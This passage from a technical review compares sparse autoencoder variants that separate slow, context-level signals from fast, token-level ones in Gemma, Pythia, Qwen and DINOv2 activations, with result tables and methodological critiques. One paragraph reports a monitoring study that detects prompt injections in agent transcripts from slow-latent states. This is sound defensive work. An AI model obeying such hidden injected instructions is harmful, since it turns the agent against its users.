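The split between the predictable and novel components therefore depends partly on the training run, much like the split between *L* and *ZD* in the classical model. Lubana and colleagues suggest a loss with two terms, one that trains the predictable component to reconstruct the activation alone and one that trains the novel component on the remainder. This would stop the two components from competing.

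### Norm and variance

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and ordinary SAEs on a billion token activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the results for web text.

| Reconstruction | Normalised squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.19 | 69% |
| TopK SAE | 0.144 | 78% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.139 | 79% |
| TFA, both components | 0.139 | 79% |
| TFA, predictable component only | 0.49 | 17% |
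| TFA, novel component only | 4.28 | 66% |
| Predictor trained without a novel component | 0.36 | 40% |

TFA matches the best ordinary SAE, and the results are similarly close for short stories and code. The predictable component supplies 80% of the reconstruction's norm but explains only 17% of the variance, while the novel component supplies 20% of the norm and explains 66%. For stories and code, the predictable component supplies 76% and 74% of the norm and explains 11% and 14% of the variance, respectively.

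The predictable and novel components are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.02. Leaving one out therefore adds an error roughly equal to its squared length. The predictable component's squared length is almost nine times that of the novel one (4.28 against 0.49).

A component can be this long and still explain little variance if it hardly changes from token to token. If every activation has the form (10, *y*) with *y* between −1 and 1, the constant 10 accounts for nearly all of the length and none of the variance. Much of the predictable component may be nearly constant in this way. The published equations for TFA contain no constant offset, so one of the two codes must represent the average activation, which is very easy to predict from earlier tokens. Subtracting the average before training would show how much of the 80% remains.

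Lubana and colleagues note that the predictable part's 80% share of the norm agrees with the 80% of variance that 500 tokens of context can explain. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because only the share of the norm includes the average activation. The predictable part explains 17% of the variance. Some of the gap between 17% and 80% is expected, since the projection fits up to 500 coefficients of either sign to each activation, whereas attention must use non-negative weights that sum to one. But the gap also means that TFA leaves most of the variance to the novel code, where the independence prior still applies.

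### Slow and fast signals

To test whether the predictable component changes slowly, Lubana and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the activations of short stories. The transform expresses each coordinate's values across the text as a sum of waves. They called waves below a tenth of the highest frequency the slow part, and the rest the fast part. The highest frequency has a period of two tokens, so the slow part contains waves with periods of 20 tokens or more. Each part makes up about half of the total.

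They then compared each code with the slow and fast parts using centred kernel alignment, a score that compares two tables of similarities between tokens and equals 1 when the tables differ only in scale.

| Code | Similarity to the slow part | Similarity to the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| TFA, predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| TFA, novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK and BatchTopK SAEs (same scores) | 0.35 | 0.54 |

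TFA clearly separates the slow signal from the fast one. Ordinary SAE codes resemble both to some degree, but the fast one more, so they also contain slow information, mixed with everything else. A fairer comparison might use only the SAE latents that stay active longest.

A weighted average of earlier codes will usually change slowly, whatever the weights. The score of 0.75 therefore needs a baseline, such as a plain running average of the last 20 activations. If the running average scored as high, the learned attention would add little to this result.

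### Stories and dialogues

For a more specific test, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories, most under 150 tokens, that switch abruptly from one event to another, and label the events. In one, two girls look at the stars until one opens her laptop and writes a Python program to average their star counts. After subtracting the average code, they compared the cosine similarity between the codes of tokens in the same event with that of tokens in different events. The predictable code was much more similar within events than across them. The novel code and the ordinary SAE codes generally had low similarity both within and across events.

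Adding noise to the activations merged the small blocks of similar tokens into larger ones, which suggests that the predictable code contains events at several scales. As noise increased, the variance explained by TFA also fell more slowly than the variance explained by the ordinary SAEs.

However, tokens of the same event are also closer together in the text than tokens of different events, and a running average would also make nearby tokens similar. Comparing only pairs the same number of tokens apart, some within an event and some across a boundary, would separate the effect of events from the effect of distance. Abrupt changes, such as the one from prose to Python, are also changes of register. The pilot study of slow directions found that they track properties such as register, so success on these stories does not require a representation of events.

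The same problem affects a test on chat transcripts. Lubana and colleagues applied the TFA they had trained on the base model to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations. In a two-dimensional map of the codes, only the predictable code clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and also ordered tokens by position. TFA's transfer to a model it was not trained on is encouraging. But most of these excerpts contain a single exchange, so the user's tokens nearly always come first, and a code that tracks position alone would separate the speakers fairly well.

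### Garden-path sentences

In a garden-path sentence such as "The old man the boat", a reader first takes "the old man" as a noun phrase and then has to reinterpret "man" as a verb. Lubana and colleagues used 50 such sentences from GPT-5 and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object of each sentence and compared the averages.

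The predictable code grouped "man" with "the boat", as the correct reading requires, while the ordinary SAE codes grouped it with "old". The similarities between the phrases' predictable codes were almost the same in the ambiguous and unambiguous versions, but the similarities between their other codes changed a lot. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable code reflects the correct parse.

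A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" cannot depend on "the boat". Any similarity between the two must come from the later tokens, whose predictable codes draw on the codes of "man" and the words before it. This could happen whatever the sentence's grammar. One would also expect a code that smooths over individual words to be insensitive to the change from "old" to "sailors".

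A better control would use a sentence in which a word belongs with the one before it, such as "The old man left the boat", where "man" should group with "old". If the predictable code still grouped "man" with the words that follow, the original result would reflect smoothing instead of syntax.

### A map that exists only in the context

In the last of these tests, the model cannot have learned the structure of the grid from its training data. Lubana and colleagues assigned nine words to the squares of a 3 × 3 grid and gave the model a 500-step random walk on the grid, written as a list of words. Language models learn from such a list which words can follow each other, and earlier work had found that their activations come to form a map of the grid. The predictable code reproduced this map clearly, while the novel code and the ordinary SAE codes reproduced it only in part.

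Smoothing could again contribute, because neighbouring squares occur close together in the walk, and averaging over recent words makes their codes more alike. Lubana and colleagues therefore edited the model's activations, replacing the final token's position on the map with that of another square, and checked whether the model's predictions moved to that square's neighbours. The edit worked for four of the nine squares with the predictable code, and for two of those four with the novel code as well. It failed with every ordinary SAE code. The success rate is modest, but this is the only one of the tests that shows an effect on the model's output, so it is better evidence than the maps and groupings.

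### Low rank within a text

The predictable code is dense, with no limit on how many of its entries can be active. About 2,000 dictionary directions contribute to it, while about 8,000 others contribute mainly to the novel code. The predictable code's effective rank is still only about 20 to 30 on sequences of stories, web text and computer code, compared with 390 to 410 for the novel code. This fits the original model *X* = *L* + *ZD* + *E* rather well, with a dense, low-rank component and a sparse one of much higher rank.

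The predictable component's low rank probably comes from the attention patterns, since nothing in the loss requires it. Lubana and colleagues found that these patterns are low-rank and organised in blocks. If all tokens within an event attended to the same earlier tokens with the same weights, they would have identical predictable codes. A story with five events would then have a predictable component of rank at most 5, however many dictionary directions it used.

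Slow change has a similar effect. In a 100-token story, the slow part defined above consists of a constant and five frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine wave, so its rank is at most 11 whatever the activations are. Smooth activations in a short text therefore have low rank almost automatically, and finding low rank there is weaker evidence about the model than finding the same rank across a corpus. Leaving the average activation in the data could reduce the effective rank further, because one very strong direction lowers the entropy of the singular values.

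A rank of 20 to 30 is close to the 24 dimensions of the channel that Deng and colleagues trained, but their channel writes to the same subspace for all texts. TFA can build a different subspace for each text from that text's activations, so the rank over a whole corpus could be far higher. The predictable component is closer to the document part in Song and Zhong's decomposition, with the advantage that it can change within a document.

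Lubana and colleagues also tried an attention layer with smaller internal matrices, which reconstructed activations about as well. They called this a promising direction but did not pursue it further. If the map applied to the earlier codes passes through only *r* numbers, the predictable code must stay within *r* dimensions over the entire corpus. Reducing *r* step by step would therefore show whether the predictable component is low-rank across texts or only within each text.

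### Size and reconstruction at equal budgets

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, from July 2026, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik criticise TFA as too large and less accurate than simpler methods. Their method learns how fast each latent's activation fades. They trained all methods with 16,384 latents on the same number of tokens, with about 20 new latents active per token. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B.

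| | BatchTopK SAE | Persistent SAE | TFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 76 million | 76 million | 1,112 million |
| Non-zero entries the decoder reads per token | 20 | 560 | 3,678 |
| Variance explained, all entries | 72.9% | 72.5% | 62.3% |
| Variance explained, 320 largest entries | 72.9% | 72.5% | 36.9% |
| Variance explained, 20 largest entries | 71.7% | 68.9% | 29.4% |

On the smaller Pythia-160M, TFA's reconstruction is closer to that of the two alternatives, at 91% compared with 93% for both. Automatically written explanations also fit TFA's novel latents less well, scoring 0.78 on Gemma, compared with 0.87 for BatchTopK and 0.89 for the best group of latents in the Persistent SAE.

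The attention layer adds about 1.07 billion parameters because each of the usual four matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns. Here the matrices operate on codes instead of activations. The smaller attention layer in *Priors in Time* partly addresses this objection. If one dimension of each matrix were 128, for example, the four would have about 8 million parameters in total. Lubana and colleagues do not give the sizes they tried, so it is unclear how far the layer can shrink without losing accuracy.

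The difference in reconstruction is harder to explain, since Lubana and colleagues found TFA to be as accurate as BatchTopK. They apparently allowed many more active latents. A plot in the conference version of *Priors in Time* shows between about 160 and 260 per token for both BatchTopK and TFA's novel code, roughly ten times as many as in the comparison by Luo and colleagues. TFA may need a large novel code to do well because its predictable component explains so little variance. Training could also be responsible, since the competition between the two codes can go wrong and Lubana and colleagues say they did little tuning. Training both methods at several sparsity budgets would separate these explanations.

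The test with only the largest entries is less fair to TFA. It penalises the predictable code for spreading over thousands of entries, although those entries vary together in only 20 to 30 directions within a text. Counting directions instead of entries, a TFA with 20 novel latents would use about 45 numbers per token and should be compared with an SAE that has 45 active latents. By Luo and colleagues' figures, TFA would still do worse, since BatchTopK explains more variance with only 20 active latents. Counting directions also favours TFA too much, because the directions change from text to text and a complete description would have to include them.

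## Sparse autoencoders with slow and fast latents

Temporal Feature Analysis stores what a token shares with its context in a dense code with thousands of entries. Two other methods keep this information in a sparse dictionary by making some latents change more slowly than others. Temporal SAEs reserve a group of latents in advance and train them to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens. Persistent SAEs give every latent a memory with a learned decay rate. Both methods relax the independence prior that *Priors in Time* describes in ordinary SAEs.

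### The contrastive loss in Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reason that the meaning of a passage changes slowly, while grammar and word choice change from token to token. They assign 20% of the latents (over 3,000 of about 16,000) to a high-level group for the slowly changing information and the other 80% to a low-level group.

Training combines two losses. The first is a nested reconstruction loss like that of a Matryoshka SAE. If $\hat{x}_t^H$ is the reconstruction from the high-level group alone and $\hat{x}_t$ the one from all latents, it is

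$$\|x_t - \hat{x}_t^H\|^2 + \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2.$$

The loss therefore trains the high-level group to explain as much as it can by itself, and the low-level group to fit what remains. No term in this loss makes the high-level latents slow.

That is the job of the contrastive loss. A training batch contains *N* pairs of adjacent tokens from different places in the corpus. Write $z_t^{(i)}$ and $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ for the high-level codes of the later and earlier token in pair *i*, and *s* for cosine similarity. The loss is

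$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t^{(j)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}.$$

The first term is low if a token's code is more similar to that of its actual predecessor than to those of the other candidates in the batch. The second term does the same in the other direction. Without the denominators, the group could minimise the loss by giving every token the same code.

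The example uses a batch of two token pairs, one from text A and one from text B, and three high-level latents. In each row of the table, both tokens of a pair have the same code.

| Code in text A | Code in text B | Similarity between texts | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.63 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1.39 |

The third latent is perfectly smooth, but using it in both texts raises the loss. The contrastive loss thus favours directions that stay constant within one text and differ between texts, like the document vectors of Song and Zhong. It discourages directions that are active on nearly every token of the corpus, which the rank-24 channel of Deng and colleagues was meant to absorb. The high-level group still needs those directions to reconstruct activations well, so the contrastive and reconstruction losses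 conflict. Counting the dense latents in each group would show where these directions end up.

### Probes, reconstruction and smoothness

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs with 20 active latents per token on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They then trained classifiers to predict three kinds of label from the codes of the last 20 tokens of MMLU questions: the question's subject (semantic), which question the token came from (contextual) and the token's part of speech (syntactic). Temporal SAEs clearly outperformed BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the semantic and contextual labels and lost little or nothing on the syntactic ones. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia and another collection of web text.

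The contextual result is the least surprising, since the contrastive loss directly trains the latents to distinguish a token's neighbours from tokens elsewhere. The semantic result is better evidence, because no training pair links different texts on the same subject. An ablation on Pythia suggests that the contrastive loss causes both results. Replacing it with a penalty on the squared distance between neighbouring codes lowered the accuracy of five-latent probes by 7 percentage points for subjects and 10 for questions, and raised it by 1 point for parts of speech.

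Temporal SAEs reconstruct activations only slightly worse than the two alternatives. On Pythia, they explain 94% of the variance, while both alternatives explain 95%. The table gives the figures for Gemma, along with two measures of smoothness. Lower values mean smoother latents. The first measure is a latent's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation vector. The second is the power in the higher half of the frequencies divided by the power in the lower half.

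| | Temporal SAE | Matryoshka SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| Largest relative change, high-level group | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 (all latents) |
| Largest relative change, low-level group | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |
| Fast-to-slow power, high-level group | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 (all latents) |
| Fast-to-slow power, low-level group | 0.91 | 0.89 | – |

Pure noise would have a power ratio of about 1, so a ratio of 0.75 does not indicate very slow latents, and a Matryoshka SAE scores almost as low without any contrastive loss. A wavelet measure, which compares changes within short stretches of text with the averages of those stretches, separates the two methods more clearly (3.85 against 7.94). All these figures are averages over every latent that fires in a text. A latent that fires only once has equal power at all frequencies, so the averages could hide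 a few very slow latents among many brief ones.

Examples suggest that such latents exist. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, the most active latents mostly switched on and off at the boundaries, but a few kept firing in the next text. Because the SAE encodes each token's activation separately, the model's activations must still have carried information from the earlier text.

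High-level latents were also better for steering, which means strengthening a latent while the model generates text. Across 30 latents in Gemma, they changed the content of the output with less damage to its coherence than latents from two Matryoshka SAEs. Steering adds the same vector at every token, which is a constant, rank-1 change to the activation matrix. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this suits latents that normally stay on for a whole passage.

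### Retraining Temporal SAEs on other models and tasks

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses temporal SAEs to track reasoning features during reinforcement learning. Two other teams have retrained temporal SAEs as a baseline, with mixed results.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo et al.) uses the same two models and layers. Its smoothness scores on Gemma match the original paper's, at 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level group. On Pythia the order is reversed, with 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the low-level group. The contrastive loss therefore does not reliably produce a smooth group.

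In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Qwen3.5-9B. They showed a language model ten strongly activating examples for each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents and asked whether the examples shared a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. The answer was yes for 16.8% of latents in the Temporal SAE and 17.2% in the BatchTopK SAE. Four fifths of a Temporal SAE's latents belong to the low-level group, so this sample would dilute a gain limited to the high-level group, but such a gain cannot have been large.

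Another test used each SAE's codes to match a passage with another from the same document that shared almost none of its words. The Temporal SAE ranked the right passage among its top five of 749 candidates 64.1% of the time, ahead of BatchTopK. It did much worse at recognising reasoning. Wang and colleagues chose latents that detect patterns such as backtracking, then tested them on reasoning passages with the typical words removed and on misleading passages that kept those words but contained no such reasoning. Averaged over both cases, the Temporal SAE was right 25.9% of the time and BatchTopK 46.6%. A latent that never fired would get 50%, since it would correctly reject every misleading passage.

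That test is harsher on these two SAEs than it looks, because the misleading passages contained the words their own latents had responded to. It still shows that a Temporal latent can depend heavily on particular words.

More fundamentally, similarity between neighbouring tokens may be the wrong thing for the loss to reward. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, observe that latents for abstract concepts often fire at scattered positions in a text rather than on adjacent tokens. When Bhalla and colleagues, working on Pythia, paired each token with a random one from the two dozen before it, the contextual probe gained 11 points but the syntactic probe lost 10. Enlarging the high-level group to half of the dictionary had nearly the same effect. The researcher's choice of split therefore partly determines what the dictionary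 contains, and the data do not show that 20% is the right value.

### Persistence in ordinary SAE latents

Luo and colleagues avoid a fixed split by first measuring how long the signals of ordinary latents last. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the dot product of the activation at token *t* with the dictionary direction of latent *j*. The persistence of the latent after τ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ active at } t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ active at } t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j\big]}.$$

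Suppose the dot product averages 1 overall, 5 on tokens where the latent is active, and 2 on tokens 64 positions later. The persistence at 64 tokens is then (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25.

The control used shuffled documents, made by joining intact sentences from different documents. In both models, persistence fell with distance $\tau$ roughly as $\tau^{-\beta}$, with β about 0.32 in natural documents and about 0.9 in shuffled ones. With these exponents, a signal retains 26% of its one-token value after 64 tokens in a natural document and 2 to 3% in a shuffled one. Continuity within sentences therefore cannot explain most of the long-range persistence.

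The shuffled control does not show whether the model carries the earlier activation forward. A natural document about volcanoes keeps mentioning volcanoes, so later tokens can activate the same direction again on their own. Shuffling removes the consistent subject as well as any activation carried forward. Measuring persistence only on later tokens unrelated to the latent's usual triggers would help separate carried-over activation from repeated activation.

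Luo and colleagues also tested whether earlier activations help reconstruct later tokens. They kept an SAE fixed and added each latent's activation from τ tokens earlier to the reconstruction, with one learned weight per latent. At a distance of one token, this removed 0.89% of the BatchTopK SAE's error on Pythia and about 0.40% on Gemma. On Gemma, the gain fell to 0.02% at 16 tokens. Activations from shuffled documents gave no gain, so earlier latents do add information beyond what the SAE extracts from the current activation, but very little.

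### A learned memory for each latent

A Persistent SAE has the same encoder as a BatchTopK SAE, which selects about 20 latents per token. The decoder, however, does not read these activations $a_t$ directly. Each latent *j* has a state that mixes its previous value with its new activation,

$$h_t = \lambda_j h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda_j)\,a_t,$$

and the decoder rebuilds the token's activation from the states of all latents. Training learns a coefficient $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999 for every latent, together with the encoder and the dictionary. The only incentive to remember is a lower reconstruction error.

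The table follows two latents that both fire with strength 10 on tokens 1, 2 and 5.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New activation | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State, λ = 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| State, λ = 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

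The fast latent follows its activations almost exactly. The slow one rises a little each time it fires and hardly falls in between, so three scattered activations become a nearly constant signal. Slow latents therefore suit the scattered firing that Der and colleagues describe. On Gemma, the new activations of the slowest 1% of latents are less smooth than those of an ordinary SAE (0.26 against 0.14), but their states are smooth (0.03). These latents fire more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, where models may gather information about the preceding text.

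The smoothness of the state is therefore partly built in, and it makes the state lag when the text changes. If the subject changes after token 5, the slow latent's state still has 77% of its value at token 10, and it takes 45 tokens to fall below a tenth. At the start of a new subject, the state takes 14 tokens of steady firing to reach half of its final level. The new activations are a better guide to exactly when a model switched from one task to another.

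The learned coefficients are much smaller than 0.95 for most latents. On Pythia-160M, the median is about 0.13 and the 95th percentile about 0.44, so at least 95% of latents lose more than half their state at every token. Luo and colleagues list five slow Gemma latents, for topics such as cosmology and ethnic conflict, with coefficients of 0.77 to 0.92, so their state halves in about 3 to 8 tokens. The distribution of coefficients barely depends on the starting values or the length of the training sequences. It shifts upwards with model size, to a median of 0.34 in Pythia-12B.

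These timescales seem far too short for the topic of a document, and the slowest directions in the pilot study lasted for more than a hundred tokens. The likely reason is that the language model's activations already contain the topic at every token, so the encoder can read it again each time and a long memory in the SAE would add little. The coefficient would then measure how much it helps to average several readings, rather than how long the signal lasts. It is still useful for ranking latents, because those with larger coefficients also have higher measured persistence in both models. In the retrained Temporal SAE, however, the two groups showed no clear difference in persistence.

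### The density of the state

As the comparison with Temporal Feature Analysis showed, a Persistent SAE reconstructs activations about as well as BatchTopK, but its decoder uses about 560 non-zero entries per token on Gemma and 475 on Pythia, far more than the nominal budget of 20.

Most of these entries are small values left over from earlier activations. Keeping only the 40 largest lowers the variance explained by less than one percentage point on Gemma and by even less on Pythia. But carried-over values as a whole can't be ignored, because they make up about half of the state's total magnitude on Pythia and about two thirds on Gemma. A fair description of a token therefore needs perhaps 40 latents rather than 20, and the reader has to know which of them fired on that token and which are left over from earlier ones.

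### Subject information in slow latents

To find out what the slow latents track, Luo and colleagues joined MMLU segments on five subjects and trained linear classifiers to predict the subject at each token. The table shows some of their results for Gemma. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Code | Order in which latents are added | Variance explained | AUC, 1% of latents | AUC, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
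| BatchTopK | random | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, running average with λ = 0.9 | random | 33% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE | random | 73% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | slowest first | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of latents in a Persistent SAE (about 160) contain nearly all the subject information that a linear classifier can extract from the full state. Selecting them required no subject labels, and using labels would have produced only a slightly better selection. This is the method's best result, since an ordinary SAE does not provide such a shortlist.

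However, the second row shows that the full dictionary of an ordinary SAE, with its activations averaged over the last several tokens, tracks the subject better than a Persistent SAE. The Persistent SAE adds a compact set of latents and a usable reconstruction, but not more information about the subject. Learning the coefficients afterwards, with the ordinary SAE's encoder fixed, preserved reconstruction but gave an AUC of only about 0.55 for the slowest 1%, so the encoder apparently has to be trained along with the memory. A baseline that ranks ordinary latents by their measured persistence and averages only the top 1% is still missing.

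In a monitoring study, Gemma 2 2B read transcripts in which an agent running on another model had encountered a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in retrieved text. A classifier trained on tokens right after the injection still detected a signal in the slow latents' states up to 350 tokens later, while the signal from fast latents and ordinary SAEs faded towards chance. Slow decay alone can hardly explain this, because a latent with λ = 0.92 retains only 0.02% of its state after 100 tokens. The same latents probably fire again later in the transcript, and Luo and colleagues also consider this part of the explanation.

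### Averages over turns, passages and frames

Averaging is a simpler way to separate slow from fast information. Der and colleagues split each activation in a conversation turn into the turn's average, which is Song and Zhong's document part computed over a turn, and a remainder. They train a single SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with half of the latents trained to reconstruct the turn's average and all of them trained to reconstruct each token's activation.

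Compared with an ordinary SAE, this raises the normalised error on single tokens only from 0.162 to 0.167 and lowers the error on turn averages from 0.355 to 0.116. A single dictionary can thus represent both kinds of information. Two separate SAEs for the average and the remainder, each with half the budget, had a higher error on single tokens (0.212). The main limitation is that the average includes tokens that come later in the turn, so it cannot show what the model had represented at a given point.

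Wang and colleagues average activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. In an SAE trained on these averages, 34.8% of latents passed their test for shared concepts, about twice the share in token-level SAEs. Another version predicts the average of the neighbouring passage, which the model processed separately. It found the matching passage in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE.

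To judge that version, they also trained a dense network on the same prediction task, and it explained 68% of the variance of the neighbouring average. Since no information could pass between the two passages inside the model, this predictability must come from what the texts have in common, such as subject, style or format. The 68% is therefore a fairly direct estimate of how much of a passage's average belongs to the document as a whole. It does not apply to single tokens, because most of their variance is specific to the token.

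Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the contrastive loss to video, pairing the same position in successive frames. The average correlation between successive frames fell from 0.435 in the original activations to 0.277 in an ordinary SAE's codes, because small changes in the image switch latents on and off. A strong contrastive loss combined with nested groups raised it to 0.462. The codes could exceed the original correlation without blurring real changes, since some directions in the original activations change more slowly than the average coordinate. But reconstruction got worse as smoothness increased, so beyond some point the loss removes real changes in the video.

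### Constant blocks in an overcomplete dictionary

Suppose *r* latents stay on through a text of *T* tokens. If $c_j$ is the column of latent *j*'s coefficients and $d_j$ its dictionary direction, their joint contribution to the activation matrix is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{r} c_j d_j^\top,$$

which has rank *r* at most. If every latent also keeps a constant value $a_j$, the sum becomes $\mathbf{1}\big(\sum_j a_j d_j\big)^\top$, where **1** is a column of *T* ones. Its rank is 1 however many latents take part. The rank rises towards *r* only as the latents drift independently of each other.

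Different texts use different slow latents, so the rank of the slow latents' contribution grows over a corpus. The slowest 1% of latents in a Persistent SAE can span up to about 160 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The high-level group of a Temporal SAE has more latents than the space has dimensions, so it could span the whole space. The contribution of slow latents can therefore be low-rank within each text without being low-rank over the whole corpus.

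Documents can share slow latents in different combinations, which also helps with the shortage of latents for document vectors. Choosing 5 out of 160 slow latents allows more than 800 million combinations. The low-rank part of each text then has its own sparse code. A fixed 24-dimensional channel cannot provide such a code, although it is still more efficient for directions that appear in every text.

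The two methods differ in how often a latent must fire to represent a constant block. In a Temporal SAE, a latent that stays on for a whole text takes up one of the 20 places on every token. In a Persistent SAE, a latent with λ = 0.95 that fires with strength 10 on every tenth token keeps its state between about 0.8 and 1.2, close to the state it would have if it fired with strength 1 on every token. It takes up a place on only a tenth of the tokens, but the decoder still reads its state on every token.

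Neither paper measures the rank of the slow part. Computing the effective rank of the slow latents' contribution, both within single texts and across many, would show how closely real slow latents match this picture. Computing the cosines between these latents' dictionary directions and the pilot study's 31 slow directions, which come from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, would show whether the two approaches found the same structure.

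## Image patches in DINOv2 and where the comparison with text fails

Researchers used sparse coding on images long before they applied it to language models. In 1996, Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary for small patches of natural photographs. Its entries resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges at particular places and angles. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that SAE training uses the same objective, squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, with activation vectors in place of pixel values.

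Olshausen and Field took their patches from scattered places in their photographs, so each patch was a separate example and its surroundings could be safely ignored. But the patches in a vision transformer tile a single image, and the tokens in a language model form a single text, yet the SAE in both cases inherits an objective that ignores neighbours. The idea of a low-rank background with sparse departures also comes from images, as in the surveillance video, so it matters how much of what holds for patches also holds for tokens.

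### Neighbouring patches in DINOv2

DINOv2 is a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without labels. The version that Mencattini and colleagues used divides an image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each. They found that a patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of patches drawn at random from the same image.

This control is stricter than the random directions that *Priors in Time* used for text, because random patches from the same image share its subject and lighting. But it does not separate content from position. Mencattini and colleagues averaged the activations at each grid position over many images, much as Song and Zhong did for positions in a text. The averages still formed a recognisable grid along their principal components, so neighbouring patches are similar partly because their positions are similar.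 Subtracting the position averages before the test would show how large this effect is.

An ordinary SAE's loss does not depend on the order of an image's patches, just as it does not depend on the order of a text's tokens. Training therefore does not favour latents that cover whole objects over latents that cover scattered pieces, and Mencattini and colleagues found many latents with holes inside the objects they should cover.

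### A smooth field and a local field

Their alternative, Spatial SAE, splits each patch's code into two parts, $z_i = s_i + r_i$. The smooth field *S* holds content that a patch shares with its neighbours, such as sky or grass. The local field *R*, which they call the innovation, holds departures from it, such as a thin pole in front of a wall. Both are sparse. Two new penalties distinguish them:

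$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{\{i,j\}} \|s_i - s_j\|^2 \;+\; \kappa\|R\|_F^2 - \sum_{\{i,j\}} \|r_i - r_j\|^2\Big].$$

The sums run over pairs of neighbouring patches. The first term penalizes differences between neighbours' smooth codes. The last term rewards differences between their local codes, and the term with κ keeps that reward from growing without limit. The constant κ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which patches are neighbours.

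The table shows the results for one latent on a strip of four patches, for which κ is 3.41. The values omit the common factor μ/2.

| Activation on the four patches | L1 norm | Penalty in the smooth field | Penalty in the local field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

The L1 norm is the same whether a latent covers two adjacent patches or two separate ones, but the smooth penalty is three times as high for the separate patches. A latent that fires on a single patch in the middle of the strip has a lower penalty in the local field.

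The encoder works in two steps:

1. An attention layer combines the activations of the 12 nearest patches into the smooth code. It does not see the patch itself.
2. A second encoder subtracts the smooth reconstruction from the patch's activation and encodes the remainder as the local code.

This resembles Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), but here the shared part is a true prediction, because it depends only on the surroundings. It is also sparse, unlike TFA's predictable code.

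### Concepts gained and detail lost

Mencattini and colleagues report that Spatial SAE improved concept recovery in 288 of 300 settings on synthetic images with known dictionaries. The 288 appears to be an average over four sparsity rules. Recovery improved in all 300 settings with TopK and with BatchTopK, but in only about 257 with ReLU.

The test provides little evidence about whether the method can find the split, because the model received the true smooth and local signals as separate inputs, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In a related set of TopK experiments, a two-part model with this advantage but no spatial penalty beat the ordinary SAE in 98% to 99% of configurations. In a further comparison, adding the penalty at its lowest strength improved the match between learned and true activations 91% of the time. At ten times that strength, it did so 79% of the time. The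 penalty therefore helps on such data, but by much less than the headline figure suggests.

The results on real activations are more informative because there the encoder has to find the split itself. The main score uses ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have labelled every pixel. For each class, such as "ceiling" or "car", the score is the accuracy (F1) of the latent whose active patches best match the labelled region, divided by the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the same activations. The table shows the results for TopK.

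| Active latents per patch | Ordinary SAE, variance explained | Ordinary SAE, concept score | Spatial SAE, variance explained | Spatial SAE, concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0 | 45.1% | 67.0 |
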